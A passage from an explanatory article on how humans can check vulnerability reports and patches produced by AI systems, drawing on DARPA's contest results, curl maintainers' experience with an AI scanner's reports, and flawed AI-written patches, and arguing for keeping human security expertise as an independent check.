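That person needs a way to tell whether the machine is right. A working attack is good evidence that a flaw is real, and a reviewer can run one without being able to write it. Confirming that a reported flaw doesn't exist is harder. The organisers of DARPA's contest sent the competing systems 13 bug reports, 5 of them false. Systems that accepted a report only if they had triggered the flaw had no good way to reject the false ones, because failing to trigger a flaw doesn't show that it is absent. Two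 systems that let a language model judge the reports got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

Maintainers have had similar trouble with reports that no human has checked. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had by November rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's free scanner, confirmed 6 as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other 9. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% comes from different reports, which outside security firms had reviewed first. The difference suggests that expert review saves maintainers a lot of work, though one project is too few to measure how much.

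The mistakes in the DARPA patches suggest what a reviewer has to know. One patch produced wrong colours at the edge of an image, which is easiest to spot for someone who knows how the library should work, though that person may know nothing about attacks. Another patch secured a component that reads XML files but left out an important setting. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to understand the attack well enough to ask how else an attacker could get in. A maintainer and a security specialist would probably catch more together than either would alone.

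Agents will take over some of this checking as they improve, and they can already attack a repaired program far more often than a person could. But an agent that misunderstands what a program is for may write a bad patch and then approve it for the same reason. Human specialists can provide an independent check, so some people must keep the skill even if agents do most of the attacking. To find out how much of that skill a reviewer needs, researchers could give Zhang and colleagues' labelled patches to experienced attackers and to programmers who know the software well, and compare which faults each group misses.
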